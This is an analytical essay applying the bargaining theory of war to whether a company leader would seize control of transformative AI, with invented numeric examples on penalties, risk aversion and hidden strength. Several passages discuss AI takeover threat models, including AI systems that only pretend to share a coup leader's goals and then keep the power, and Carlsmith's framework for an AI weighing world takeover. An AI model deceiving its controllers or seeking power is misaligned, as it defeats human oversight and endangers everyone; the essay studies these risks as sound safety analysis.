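# The bargaining theory of war applied to seizing control of transformative AI

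## Why costly conflict is a puzzle

The bargaining theory of war, from political science, treats war as a failed negotiation. Two sides want the same thing, such as territory, money or influence, and can either divide it by agreement or fight over it. Fighting kills people and wrecks property, so what remains afterward is worth less than what the two sides could have divided at the start. Some division of the original prize would therefore have left both of them better off than the war did, and scholars use the theory to explain why they failed to agree on one. The theory was developed for states, but the same reasoning applies to any two parties that want the same prize and would suffer losses by fighting over it.

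The head of a company building transformative AI (the leader) may one day have to choose between a seizure and a settlement. Transformative AI is AI able to change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, including who holds power. A seizure is an attempt to take control of the technology, and through it of the state or the future, by illegitimate means. A settlement is any agreed or lawful division of wealth and power that both sides accept instead of fighting. The other side is the rest of society, made up of the government, the public, the shareholders and the rival companies, treated at first as a single player for simplicity. A seizure might fail, and even a successful one would probably destroy some of the prize's value. A settlement would bring the leader less than everything, but with much less risk. The question is when a rational leader would still choose the seizure.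 "Rational" here means only that the leader weighs the options consistently by his or her own values, however bad those values are.

### Conflict as bargaining

This view of conflict goes back at least to the economist Thomas Schelling, whose *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) argued that most conflicts are bargaining situations, because how well each side does depends heavily on what the other decides to do. Opponents have clashing interests, but they also share an interest in avoiding damage that hurts them both. Schelling thought pure conflict, with no shared interest, would arise only in a war of complete extermination. A strike is more typical, since workers gain little by bankrupting their employer. The most successful strike may be one that never takes place, because the threat alone wins the concession.

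People can overlook that adversaries' common and conflicting interests may be inseparable. In a preface written twenty years after *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling recalled what he heard from John Strachey, a former British defence minister who had spent much of his life writing about class struggle and war. Until he read the book, Strachey had supposed that the two kinds of interest could always be separated. Schelling also acknowledged that his method assumes people calculate, and he warned that its results might be a good approximation of how people behave or a caricature of it.

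### Why an expected gain does not explain a war

The modern form of the theory comes from the political scientist James Fearon. His paper *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives three possible explanations for why wars recur although they are costly. Leaders may be irrational. They may enjoy the benefits of war while soldiers and citizens bear the costs. Or they may weigh all the costs and risks sensibly and fight anyway. Fearon examined only the last possibility, and treated each state as if it were one person. He thought the other two also mattered, but wanted to understand when sensible leaders fight to see how much war the others have to account for.

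Fearon argues that expecting to gain from war isn't enough to explain why sensible leaders fight, because a deal could leave both sides better off. The usual explanation, that war happens when its expected benefits exceed its expected costs, doesn't compare war with such a deal. In Fearon's example, two people can keep $100 if they agree on how to split it. Either can instead start a fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. The fight is then worth $30 to each (half of $100, less $20). Both expect to gain from fighting, but both would do better with any split that gives each more than $30, such as $50 each, or $65 and $35. To explain a fight, one has to explain why they agreed on none of these splits.

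The example relies on a distinction between two kinds of inefficiency. A war is inefficient *ex post*, after the event, if both sides would have done better to reach the same final outcome without fighting. This is true of every war in which both sides lose something by fighting, including a war that the victor wanted and is glad to have fought. A war is inefficient *ex ante*, before the event, if at the outset there was a deal that both sides preferred to the gamble of fighting. Fearon argued that even "wanted" wars are inefficient *ex ante*, whereas many scholars had assumed that no deal could have satisfied both sides. Both sides know in advance that they will lose something by fighting, and this shared knowledge makes room for a deal. The question is then why rational parties fight when fighting destroys value that they could have divided, which the political scientist Robert Powell later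 called the inefficiency puzzle.

Other familiar explanations fail the same test. One is anarchy, the absence of any government above states that could punish them for using force. Anarchy explains why nothing stops a state from attacking, but not why a state would choose war over a less destructive option. Another is preventive war, in which a declining state attacks a rising rival before the rival becomes too strong. Fearon asked why the rising state, which does not want to be attacked while it is still weak, would not simply offer enough concessions to prevent the attack. Both explanations are partly right, as he went on to show, but each needs a further step to explain why the states fail to reach a deal.

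Fearon's argument concerns states, but one can infer from it that the value of controlling transformative AI is not enough to explain why a company leader would seize it. A more valuable prize makes a seizure more attractive, but it also makes a share of the prize more attractive.

### The bargaining range

Powell's version of the model shows exactly how much room for a deal there is. In the set-up that Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), uses, two states, A and B, dispute a territory, and the whole prize is worth 1. Four symbols describe the situation:

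- p is A's chance of winning a war.
- d is the fraction of the prize that fighting destroys.
- q is A's share if nothing changes.
- x is the share that B offers A.

The winner of a war takes the remaining 1 − d of the prize, and the loser gets nothing. A wins with probability p, so fighting is worth p(1 − d) to A. B wins with probability 1 − p, so fighting is worth (1 − p)(1 − d) to B. Together the two sides expect 1 − d from a war and 1 from a peaceful division, a difference of d.

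A will accept any offer x of at least p(1 − d), since it can expect that much from fighting. B keeps 1 − x, and will accept a deal as long as this is at least (1 − p)(1 − d). The most that B can concede is therefore 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d), which works out as p(1 − d) + d. So the least that A needs is p(1 − d), the most that B can give is p(1 − d) + d, and the gap between them is always d. This gap is the bargaining range, the set of divisions that both sides prefer to fighting. (At its two ends, one side is merely indifferent.)

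The range exists whatever the balance of strength. The table uses invented numbers, with war destroying a fifth of the prize (d = 0.2).

| A's chance of winning (p) | Least that A accepts | Most that B concedes | Width of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.2 |

A strong A gets a larger share than a weak A, but it has no more reason to fight if B makes a suitable offer. The danger comes from a mismatch between strength and share. If A has a 0.9 chance of winning but holds only half the prize (q = 0.5), it would rather fight, for an expected 0.72, than keep its current share. B can still avoid war by conceding 0.72 to A, which leaves B with 0.28 instead of the 0.08 it would expect from fighting.

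Where the two sides settle within the range depends on how they bargain. In Powell's set-up, B makes the only offer, so B gives A the minimum it will accept and keeps everything saved by avoiding war. In Fearon's version, A moves first and presents B with a fait accompli, and with full information A takes as much as B will tolerate. A division that both sides prefer to war can therefore be very harsh. Mohseni (2026) makes the general point in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* that bargaining guarantees each party only its disagreement point, which is what it would get if the talks failed. The theory doesn't guarantee that the settlement is fair, or even that it is better than what the weaker party had before the stronger one appeared.

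Fearon listed three assumptions that the result needs. First, there must be a true probability that one side would win, and both sides must know that there is one, even if their estimates of it differ. Second, neither side may be risk-loving, meaning that each must like half the prize at least as much as an even chance of all or nothing. If both sides dislike risk, the range of deals they both prefer to fighting is wider, and some deal would be better than fighting even if fighting had no costs. Fearon compared a ruler who loves risk to a compulsive gambler and doubted that many such rulers have existed, though he thought Hitler might have been one. Powell replied that even gamblers could agree to draw lots at the same odds and avoid the destruction. Third, the parties must be able to divide the prize as finely as they need to.

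Powell also assumes that the damage, d, is a fraction of the prize, so doubling the prize doubles the damage. Fearon instead gives each side its own cost of fighting, measured relative to the value of winning. In his notation, the bargaining range runs from p minus A's cost to p plus B's cost. If the stakes grow while the damage stays the same, these relative costs shrink and the range narrows, though it does not close. It is unclear which version better describes a struggle over transformative AI. Some of the harm would grow with the prize, because a fight could damage the technology itself or the economy that depends on it. Other costs, such as a prison sentence for the leader, do not depend on the size of the prize. If fixed costs dominate, an enormous prize does make a settlement more fragile, because a smaller bargaining mistake is enough to miss the range.

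Powell also found one implication of the model hard to reconcile with history. If both sides know everything relevant, the threatened side always prefers to make concessions, however large. Yet in 1939 the British government became more willing to fight as it learned more about Hitler's aims. A few days before the war Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, wrote of Hitler's demand for land in the East that "I don't see any way of accommodating him." Uncertainty had mattered a great deal earlier in the decade, when Britain and France made repeated concessions, hoping to find out what would satisfy Germany. But by the end, what Britain had learned about Hitler's aims made war likely, so something other than missing information must be able to prevent a deal.

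### Three answers to the puzzle

Fearon proposed three ways in which rational opponents could end up fighting although fighting is wasteful:

- **Private information** is something that one side knows about its strength or intentions and the other does not, and because each side can gain by bluffing or by hiding what it has, the two may fail to find a deal that both would accept.
- **A commitment problem** is a situation in which a deal better than fighting exists, but one side would later gain by breaking it and the other knows this.
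- **An indivisible prize** is one that nobody can split in a way that satisfies both sides, so that no available division falls within the bargaining range.

Fearon had doubts about indivisible prizes as an explanation for war. He pointed out that most disputes have many parts, and that the two sides can usually make up for an awkward division by paying money, conceding on another issue, or taking turns. When they don't, he suspected that the obstacle was generally domestic politics rather than the nature of the prize. Powell went further and argued that indivisibility is a commitment problem, which leaves two basic explanations instead of three.

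The classification is useful mainly because different failures call for different remedies. Better information can help two parties who misjudge each other's strength, but not a party that understands its opponent perfectly and expects to be cheated later. The classification does not by itself predict which disputes will turn violent. Fearon granted that states always have secrets and always lack a higher authority to enforce their agreements, so neither fact can explain why one dispute ends in war and another in a treaty. The explanation has to come from quantities that vary from case to case, such as the cost of fighting and how fast the balance of power is changing.

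### The theory in writing on AI

Several works apply the theory to AI, but mostly to conflicts that don't involve a company leader. Goldstein (2025), in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies it to a conflict between humanity and AI systems, and the essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies it to states racing to build superintelligence. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could credibly promise not to use powerful AI to threaten the survival of other countries. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) draws on Fearon and Powell to discuss AI agents that cannot trust one another when the stakes are high. Mohseni comes closest to the company leader's case in a short passage, though his model sets humans against AI. He notes that if AI remains a tool, the second party to the bargain is the people who control it, and what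 matters is how much they care about everyone else. None of these works analyzes the leader's decision step by step, so that analysis has to come from the bargaining model itself.

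## What share a company leader would accept instead of seizing control

In Powell's model, the leader can take the place of state A and the rest of society the place of state B. The prize, worth 1, is everything that control of transformative AI would bring, including the wealth it generates and the power to decide how people use it. The leader already holds a lawful share of this prize, q, which consists of equity, office and influence. The numbers in this and the other examples about the leader are invented. Suppose the company will capture a fifth of the technology's value and the leader owns a tenth of the company, so the equity is worth 0.02 of the prize. As chief executive, the leader also decides what the company builds and whom it serves, and has the political influence that comes with the job. If office and influence are together worth another 0.03, q is 0.05.

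A leader who tries to seize everything puts this share at risk. In Powell's model, the loser of a fight gets nothing, so a leader who failed would lose their equity, office and influence. They would probably also be punished, for example with a long prison sentence, and end up worse off than someone who never had a share. The symbol k stands for this punishment, which Powell's model doesn't include.

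### Why a profitable attempt can still be a mistake

Suppose the leader has a one in five chance of success (p = 0.2), a fight destroys a quarter of the prize (d = 0.25), and, for now, there is no penalty. An attempt is then worth 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15 to the leader, three times the lawful share of 0.05. A leader who compared only these two values, and did not mind risk, would make the attempt.

But a fight would also hurt the rest of society. It has a 0.8 chance of keeping the 0.75 that survives, which is worth 0.60, so it would do better to concede any share below 0.40 than to fight. Every division that gives the leader between 0.15 and 0.40 is therefore better for both sides than a seizure attempt. If they agreed on 0.25, for example, the leader would get 0.10 more than an attempt is worth, and the rest of society would keep 0.75 instead of an expected 0.60.

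As in Fearon's $100 example, a positive expected gain is not enough to make a seizure rational. Comparing the attempt with the lawful share of 0.05 is right only if the leader can get no more than that without fighting, which depends on whether anyone can offer more.

The example assumes that a fight does the same damage whoever wins. A plot that the authorities stop early might do much less. If a failed attempt destroyed only 0.05 of the prize, the rest of society would expect 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76 from a fight and would concede no more than 0.24. The leader would still need at least 0.15, so the bargaining range would shrink from 0.25 to 0.09, which equals the expected damage from a fight. A society that is confident it can stop a seizure with little damage has less reason to make concessions and, if its confidence is justified, less to fear from an attempt.

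### Penalties and risk aversion

A penalty of k for failure makes the attempt less attractive without any concession to the leader. The leader loses k with probability 0.8, so the attempt is now worth 0.15 − 0.8k. If k is 0.1, the attempt is worth 0.07, still slightly more than the lawful share. If k is 0.2, it is worth −0.01, and the leader does better to keep the lawful share. The two options are worth the same when k is 0.125.

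The penalty also widens the bargaining range, because it lowers the smallest share the leader will accept without changing the largest share the rest of society will concede. With k at 0.1, any share from 0.07 to 0.40 is better for both sides than a fight. Punishment and concessions are therefore substitutes, and a society that can credibly threaten a large enough punishment does not have to offer the leader anything new.

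Because k measures punishment as a fraction of the prize, a penalty of 0.125 means the leader would have to dislike the punishment as much as losing an eighth of everything transformative AI could bring, or two and a half times the entire lawful share. If the prize is control over most of the world's economy, and the leader values every additional part of it equally, it is hard to think of a punishment that severe. But few people value each additional part equally. The first billion dollars changes a person's life more than the hundredth, and someone who sees wealth and power this way will be reluctant to risk a comfortable position for a small chance of everything.

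Economists call this reluctance risk aversion, and they often represent it by setting the value of a share equal to its square root, so that a share four times as large is only twice as good. An attempt with a 0.2 chance of winning a share of 0.75 is then worth 0.2 × √0.75, or about 0.17. A guaranteed share of 0.03 is worth the same, since √0.03 is also about 0.17. This is less than the lawful share of 0.05, so a leader with these preferences would not attempt a seizure even if there were no penalty.

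Risk aversion matters most when an attempt to seize control is unlikely to succeed. The table shows the guaranteed share that the leader would value as much as making an attempt, assuming the attempt destroys a quarter of the prize and carries no penalty.

| Chance of success (p) | Leader who is indifferent to risk | Leader with square-root preferences |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
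| 0.9 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

Risk aversion and penalties both depend on a low chance of success, p, to deter an attempt. Risk aversion removes four-fifths of the attempt's value at p = 0.2 but only a tenth at p = 0.9. Penalties also deter less as p rises, because the leader incurs them only after failing. A penalty of 0.2 lowers the attempt's value by 0.16 at p = 0.2 but by only 0.02 at p = 0.9. With a lawful share of 0.05 and no penalty, the cautious leader in the table would prefer the attempt once p rose above about 0.26.

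### When AI makes seizure cheap

Until now, seizing a state has required a great deal of help. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) points out that even dictators rely on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. Coup attempts are rare in established democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. AI systems that could replace all these people, and that were loyal to one person, would let that person seize power without winning anyone over. Forethought considers the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials the most likely to stage such a coup. Its argument concerns systems that surpass top human experts in the skills that matter for seizing power. Such systems would be far more capable than any that existed when the report appeared.

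In the bargaining model, using AI instead of human helpers could make an attempt to seize control worth more to the leader. If helpers took 0.4 of whatever the leader won as their reward, the attempt in the first example would be worth 0.09 to the leader instead of 0.15. A leader who used AI could keep everything. There would also be fewer people to refuse an order or warn the authorities, which would raise p. A seizure that met little resistance might also destroy less, which would lower d.

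The fall in d is what narrows the bargaining range. The table keeps the leader's chance of success at 0.2, again with no penalty.

| Fraction destroyed (d) | Least that the leader accepts | Most that the rest of society concedes | Width of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.150 | 0.400 | 0.25 |
| 0.10 | 0.180 | 0.280 | 0.10 |
| 0.02 | 0.196 | 0.216 | 0.02 |

As long as a fight destroys something, some deal is better for both sides, but the less it destroys, the smaller the range of such deals. Negotiating a settlement and checking that everyone keeps to it would also use up part of the prize. If this took 5% of the prize, a settlement would still be worthwhile when a fight destroys 10%, but not when it destroys 2%. When a fight destroys little, a small misjudgement of the leader's chances could also prevent a settlement.

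If there is no penalty, by contrast, a rise in p, the leader's chance of success, moves the range in the leader's favour without narrowing it. If p were 0.9 and a fight would destroy only 0.02 of the prize, the range would run from 0.88 to 0.90. The rest of society would have to hand over almost nine-tenths of the prize to someone whose lawful share is 0.05. Both sides would do slightly better than in a fight, but most people would find the outcome hard to distinguish from a successful seizure.

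One risk of seizing control may not shrink as AI becomes more capable. Forethought warns that people might attempt a coup with AI systems that only pretend to share their goals. Such a coup could succeed for a while, until the AI systems took power. A leader who uses AI because humans would refuse to help would struggle to prevent this, because the leader had to exclude the people who might have monitored the AI.

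Suppose there is a 0.3 chance that the AI keeps the power it seizes instead of handing it to the leader. In the last example, where success against the rest of society is nearly certain, the value of the attempt to the leader falls from 0.88 to 0.62. The most that the rest of society would concede stays at 0.90, because it loses the prize whether the leader or the AI ends up with it. The range of shares that both sides would accept therefore widens from 0.02 to 0.28.

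The danger that AI systems will escape human control gives the leader a reason to settle only if the leader believes in it, and someone who has spent years building these systems may trust them more than outsiders do. The systems might also escape after a settlement, so only the additional risk from seizing control counts in favor of settling.

### Is compromise usually the better choice?

The most detailed accounts of when a takeover would be rational concern AI systems, not people. Carlsmith (2024), in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, compares an AI's favourite plan for taking over the world with its best alternative that involves no takeover. He thinks that the choice between them depends on five factors:

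- how satisfied the AI would be with the alternative
- how much it values the situation it would be in after a successful takeover, which he calls ambition
- how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way, which he calls inhibition
- how likely the takeover is to succeed
- how much it dislikes the outcomes in which it tries and fails

Four of these have counterparts in the leader's case: the lawful share, the value of what remains after a fight, the chance of success and the loss from failure. Inhibition, which is new, means that a leader might refuse to lie, threaten or kill even when doing so would be to their advantage. One can represent this by subtracting a further amount from the value of the attempt. If that amount were 0.1 of the prize, the attempt in the first example would be worth 0.05 instead of 0.15, no better than the lawful share.

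Carlsmith uses the five factors to show how much the usual argument for expecting an AI takeover depends on the assumption that the AI could take over very easily and in many different ways. This is close to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate everyone else. Such an AI hardly needs to consider failure and can probably find a route to power that its inhibitions don't rule out, so even a slight preference for being in control is enough to motivate a takeover. Without that assumption, all five factors matter. In one well-known thought experiment, an AI whose only task is to make a single paperclip takes over the world to make sure it has succeeded. Carlsmith remarks that this plan would look less appealing if it carried even a 1% chance that the AI would be shut down and the paperclip destroyed.

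This framework carries over easily to people, and Carlsmith explains it with a human example in a later essay, *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025). An employee could try to steal $10 million by hacking her company's payment system. She has about an even chance of getting away with it, but if she does, she will have to live abroad under a false identity. Whether she tries depends on how much she likes her present life, wants the money on those terms, minds lying and stealing, and fears getting caught. He adds that societies prevent crime by making it hard and by teaching children that it is wrong.

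Unlike this employee, a company leader is already rich and influential, so the lawful alternative is probably very satisfying, unless the leader wants control itself. But the leader's inhibitions may be less of an obstacle than they seem. Forethought notes that some misuse of AI to gain power shades into legal activities such as lobbying, so a leader might never face a step that feels like a crime. And if AI systems do the work, the leader has to overcome only their own scruples, whereas a conventional coup has to overcome those of many people.

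Forethought also suggests that many people might seize power only if an easy opportunity came their way. In the framework's terms, they are ambitious enough to act when success is likely and they would lose little by trying, but not ambitious enough to work towards it. If so, a leader's sincere lack of interest in power today, when an attempt would almost certainly fail, is weak evidence of what they would do later.

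Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, replied to the 2024 post that it missed the main reason to be less worried about a takeover. An AI that wanted paperclips could campaign for the right to own its labour, sell its services and buy an enormous number of paperclips with the money. A violent takeover would take more resources and be riskier, because others, including AI systems with different goals, would fight back, and the plan might be discovered early or fail. Barnett concluded that trade and compromise generally look better to anyone who is at least somewhat averse to risk. Another commenter objected that these problems only show that takeover would not be easy. Barnett replied that even an easy takeover might not be worth it, because as takeover becomes easier, its benefits may also fall relative to those of compromise.

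Some of this applies even better to a human leader. The AI in his example would first have to win the right to own property, but the leader already has that right, and lawyers and courts to protect it. Most people are also somewhat averse to risk, although those who rise to the top of a fast-moving industry may be less so.

Still, the argument conflates compromise in general with accepting the division the law already provides. Because fighting is wasteful, some division would be better for both sides, but the lawful one may not be. In the first example, the leader's lawful share is 0.05, below the bargaining range, which starts at 0.15. Barnett's point about falling benefits is sound if lawful wealth and influence grow along with the ability to seize more. If a seizure were certain to succeed but destroyed a quarter of the prize, a leader who already held 0.70 would gain only 0.05 from it,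 while a leader who held 0.05 would gain 0.70. So whether compromise is the better choice depends on how well the leader's lawful share keeps up with the leader's strength.

Barnett also argued that people's values differ widely, and that if this were enough to make powerful agents seize control, there would have been far more attempts in the past. This is a reasonable reply to anyone who thinks a difference in values is enough to make AI systems seize control. It is less reassuring about company leaders, because nearly all the people who refrained in the past would have needed many willing helpers, and Forethought argues that AI could remove that need.

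### Leaders who gain while others pay

Fearon had set aside wars in which leaders enjoy the gains while others bear the losses. In *Political Bias and War*, the economists Jackson and Morelli (2007) found that this split can prevent a deal even when both sides know each other's strength and can make binding agreements. They define a leader's political bias as the leader's share of the country's gains from war divided by the leader's share of its losses. A leader who would keep 30% of the gains but bear 10% of the losses has a bias of 3. A leader with a bias of 1 weighs war as the whole country would. The gains can include power, fame or a better chance of re-election as well as money. A leader who would lose office after a defeat can have a bias below 1.

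In one of Jackson and Morelli's examples, two countries each have wealth of 100 and an equal chance of winning a war. War costs each of them 10, and the winner takes 40 from the loser. Each country can expect to win 20 and lose 30, so an unbiased leader would not attack. A leader with a bias above 1.5 would attack, because to that leader the gains outweigh the losses. If one leader has a bias of 3 and the other has none, the unbiased leader can prevent war by paying exactly 10. The unbiased leader will pay no more than that, because it equals the country's expected net loss from a war. A leader with a bias above 3 would demand more, so there would be no deal. War is also unavoidable if both leaders have a bias of 3. Jackson and Morelli prove that two unbiased leaders can always find a payment that prevents war, provided that the side receiving it can commit to peace.

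They also found that a biased leader can be useful to the people they represent. In the example, the country whose leader has a bias of 3 collects 10 without fighting. Citizens may therefore prefer a leader who is more aggressive than they are, as long as the bias is not strong enough to cause a war they don't want. Similarly, a company's shareholders might benefit from a chief executive who seems willing to defy the government, because the government might offer the company better terms.

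A company leader's bias could be extreme. Someone who owns a tenth of a company but would personally keep nine-tenths of what a seizure won has a bias of 9 relative to the company as a whole. Jackson and Morelli assume that a leader takes the same share of a peaceful payment as of the gains from war, but a concession to a company, such as a lucrative contract or a tax break, mostly benefits its other owners. In the first example, the leader needs another 0.10 of the prize to give up the attempt. If the leader received this only through a tenth of the equity, the rest of society would have to give the company an additional 1.0, the entire prize. An offer would therefore have to benefit the leader personally, perhaps through a larger stake or a public role.

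If the leader can bargain personally, it no longer matters that other people bear the costs, as long as they have a voice in the bargain. Suppose a seizure does not reduce what the leader would win but does harm worth 0.25 to everyone else, whoever wins. The leader now needs a share of at least 0.20, and the rest of society would concede up to 0.45 to avoid the harm. The range is as wide as before, but it has moved in the leader's favour.

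Society's negotiators may be biased too. If the officials who speak for the rest of society feel only a fifth of the harm, they will concede no more than 0.25, and the width of the bargaining range shrinks from 0.25 to 0.05. Officials are likely to discount harm to foreigners in this way. Forethought thinks that a coup in the country with the most advanced AI could eventually give its leaders control over the rest of the world, but a national government might count only its own citizens' losses when deciding how much to concede.

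## Hidden capabilities and hidden intentions

In the examples so far, both sides have known the leader's chance of success. In practice, the leader would probably know more about it than anyone outside the company, so the two sides could fail to reach a deal that would have suited them both.

### Why ignorance alone does not cause a fight

Suppose a fight would destroy a fifth of the prize (d = 0.2) and there is no penalty for failure. The leader is strong with probability 0.3 and otherwise weak. A strong leader has a 0.6 chance of success, and a weak one has a 0.2 chance. If neither side knows which type the leader is, both will use the average chance of success, 0.32. A leader who is indifferent to risk will then accept a share of 0.256, leaving 0.744 for the rest of society. Society would keep the same share on average if everyone knew the leader's type, so shared ignorance does no harm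 here.

Different beliefs about relative strength are more dangerous. A leader who knows they are strong will want at least 0.48, but the rest of society, if convinced that the leader is weak, will concede at most 0.36. The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength. In Fearon's $100 example, if both people are certain of winning, each values the fight at $80, and no division of the $100 gives both that much.

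Fearon thought that the disagreement itself needed explaining. Leaders may believe their own propaganda, or their analysts may reach different conclusions from the same facts because the world is complicated. But on a strict definition of rationality, two rational people with the same information should reach the same estimate, so they can disagree only if one knows something the other doesn't. Even then, each side should realize that its own estimate is unreliable, because the other side has information too. Both could gain by pooling what they know, since a shared estimate would show them which deals were better than fighting. Fearon therefore also had to explain what stops them from doing so.

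The same question arises when the sides agree about strength but one misjudges how much the other minds fighting. The government might know that the leader has a 0.2 chance of success and still be wrong about how much the leader fears prison or wants control.

### Gambling on a low offer

Now suppose the leader knows whether they are strong or weak, but the rest of society knows only the probability of each. Society can offer 0.48, which satisfies either kind of leader, or 0.16, which satisfies only a weak one. Any offer in between gives a weak leader more than necessary without satisfying a strong one.

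| Share offered | Society's payoff if the leader is weak | Society's payoff if the leader is strong | Average | Chance of a seizure attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0% |
| 0.16 | 0.84 | 0.32 | 0.684 | 30% |

The low offer is better for the rest of society on average, although it provokes a seizure attempt 30% of the time. Powell calls this a risk-return trade-off, because a larger offer is more likely to keep the peace but leaves less for the side that makes it. The low offer leaves the rest of society 0.32 better off than the larger offer would if the leader is weak, and 0.20 worse off if the leader is strong, so it is better on average when the probability of a strong leader is below about 62%.

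When the gamble fails, society loses 0.20, the amount that the fight destroys. Society should therefore be more willing to gamble when a fight would be less destructive. If a fight destroyed only 2% of the prize, the low offer would be better on average even if society were 90% sure that the leader was strong. AI that made seizure less destructive would narrow the bargaining range and also encourage the rest of society to take bigger risks.

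Averages may make the gamble look better than it is. The 0.32 that society expects against a strong leader averages a 40% chance of keeping most of the prize and a 60% chance of losing everything. A society with the same square-root preferences as the cautious leader in the earlier example would make the low offer only if the probability of a strong leader were below about 35%, so it would still make that offer at the 30% in this example.

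### Why the leader's word is not enough

The rest of society can't learn how strong the leader is just by asking. If it believed the answer, a weak leader could get 0.48 instead of 0.16 by claiming to be strong, so weak and strong leaders alike would make that claim. Fearon proved a more general result for cases where talk doesn't directly affect either side's payoff. The side making a demand will demand the same whatever the other side says, unless it chooses its demands at random.

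Fearon's example is the crisis of July 1914. On 21 July, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate threats or military action against Serbia. This was true, but it had little effect in Berlin, where the German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". The Germans knew that Russia would say the same thing if it were bluffing.

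A claim is more convincing if making it requires a sacrifice that a weaker side would not make. States can mobilize troops, sign alliances or stake their leaders' reputations on a threat, although such steps can bring a war closer. A company leader has fewer options. Any demonstration that convinced a government that the leader could seize control would probably also give it grounds to arrest them.

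A strong leader may not even want to convince anyone of their strength. In the example, the rest of society offers the least it thinks the leader will accept, so a strong leader who is believed gets 0.48 from a settlement, the same as they expect from a fight. Society keeps everything the two sides save by not fighting. The leader would gain from being believed only if the bargaining gave them some of this saving.

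Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, found that whether a mediator or a better negotiating procedure can rule out war depends on what the two sides don't know about each other. If they are uncertain only about how much war would harm the other side, some procedures always prevent it. If they are uncertain about each other's strength and fighting would do little damage, every procedure that lets either side walk away carries some risk of war. To cover every possible procedure, Fey and Ramsay only had to study those in which each side reports its private information and has no reason to lie. Whatever two sides can achieve by any other procedure, they can also achieve by one of these, so if none of these rules out war, no other procedure can.

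The leader's case shows why the two kinds of uncertainty differ. Suppose everyone knows that the leader has a 0.4 chance of success, but only the leader knows how much they fear prison. A leader with no fear of prison needs an offer of at least 0.32 to keep the peace, and any other leader needs less. The rest of society would concede up to 0.52 however much the leader fears prison, so an offer of 0.32 is certain to keep the peace and is much better for society than fighting.

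In the example with strong and weak leaders, society must offer 0.48 to be certain of peace, which leaves it with 0.52. Because the leader is probably weak, society expects 0.544 from a fight, so it would rather fight. It cannot offer 0.48 only to strong leaders, because weak ones would claim to be strong. If a fight destroyed half the prize, an offer of 0.30 would satisfy both kinds of leader, and society would prefer to make that offer because it would keep 0.70 instead of the 0.34 it would expect from fighting.

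### Reasons to hide strength

States often exaggerate their strength. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) describes how the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". He hoped the United States would give up the race and make concessions, but the Americans built missiles faster instead. When they discovered in 1961 that they had overestimated the Soviet arsenal, they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

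But states also hide their strength when showing it would provoke a response. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret between 1979 and 1990. It feared isolation or retaliation if anyone discovered the programme. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that secrecy also helped it avoid a race with its rivals.

A company leader's position is more like South Africa's. A state that learns a foreign rival is strong may have no better response than to make concessions, but a government that learns this about a company on its own territory can inspect it, restrict it or take it over. Suppose such measures would cut a strong leader's chance of success from 0.6 to 0.3. Admitting to strength would then halve the value of an attempt, from 0.48 to 0.24. A leader who expects intervention therefore has a reason to seem harmless, while one who hopes for a generous offer has a reason to exaggerate their strength.

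Some advantages also disappear once the leader demonstrates them. A secret flaw in a computer system is useful only until the system's owner learns of it and repairs it. Fearon describes a similar difficulty before Japan's war with Russia in 1904. The Russians were almost certain that they would win and refused to compromise, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. It would have preferred a compromise, but the Russians had no reason to believe it if it simply announced its strength, and explaining how it planned to win would have made victory less likely.

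When leaders hide their strength, the strong imitate the weak rather than the reverse, so the government learns nothing from a company's modest account of its abilities. Commercial incentives make this worse. A company has reason to boast about its technology to attract investors, customers and recruits, but also to play down the dangers to avoid regulation. A government that hears both messages from the same company has grounds to discount each.

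Intentions are even easier to hide than capabilities. A leader planning a seizure and one who would never consider it will both deny any interest in power. Even an honest denial may be unreliable if, as Forethought suggests, many people would seize power only when an easy opportunity arose.

A side that hides its intentions can also end up badly informed about its opponent. In July 1914, the German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, did not want Germany to look like the aggressor, so he avoided asking Britain directly what it would do in a war. Fearon suggests that, as a result, the British foreign secretary may not have realized until 29 July that Germany needed a stronger warning. By then, it was harder for Austria and Germany to back down.

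A leader considering a seizure could not ask the government how it would respond. If the government kept all its defences secret, the leader might underestimate them and make an attempt that better information would have prevented. The government should therefore publicize the defences that still work when people know about them.

### What outsiders can learn about AI

Goldstein argues that humans and AI systems would be especially likely to disagree about who would win a war between them. He gives three main reasons: AI capabilities are hard to measure, AI systems are hard to interpret, and humans and AI systems may analyze the same information differently. Some of these reasons apply more than others when the opponent is a human leader who controls AI.

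Capabilities are still hard to measure. As Goldstein points out, nobody knows how to turn a score on a multiple-choice test into a chance of winning a conflict. There are also no earlier conflicts of this kind to learn from, whereas human enemies have often fought before. But this difficulty alone would do no harm, because it would leave both sides equally uncertain. The danger is that the leading company has better access to information than outsiders do, since it can test a model for months before they see it and knows which results it has chosen not to publish.

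Others can partly interpret a human leader's intentions because the leader has a past, colleagues who might talk, and motives that people can understand. But the leader's AI systems are as hard to interpret as any others, and the leader may misjudge them too. A leader who is confident because of private information can therefore still be wrong.

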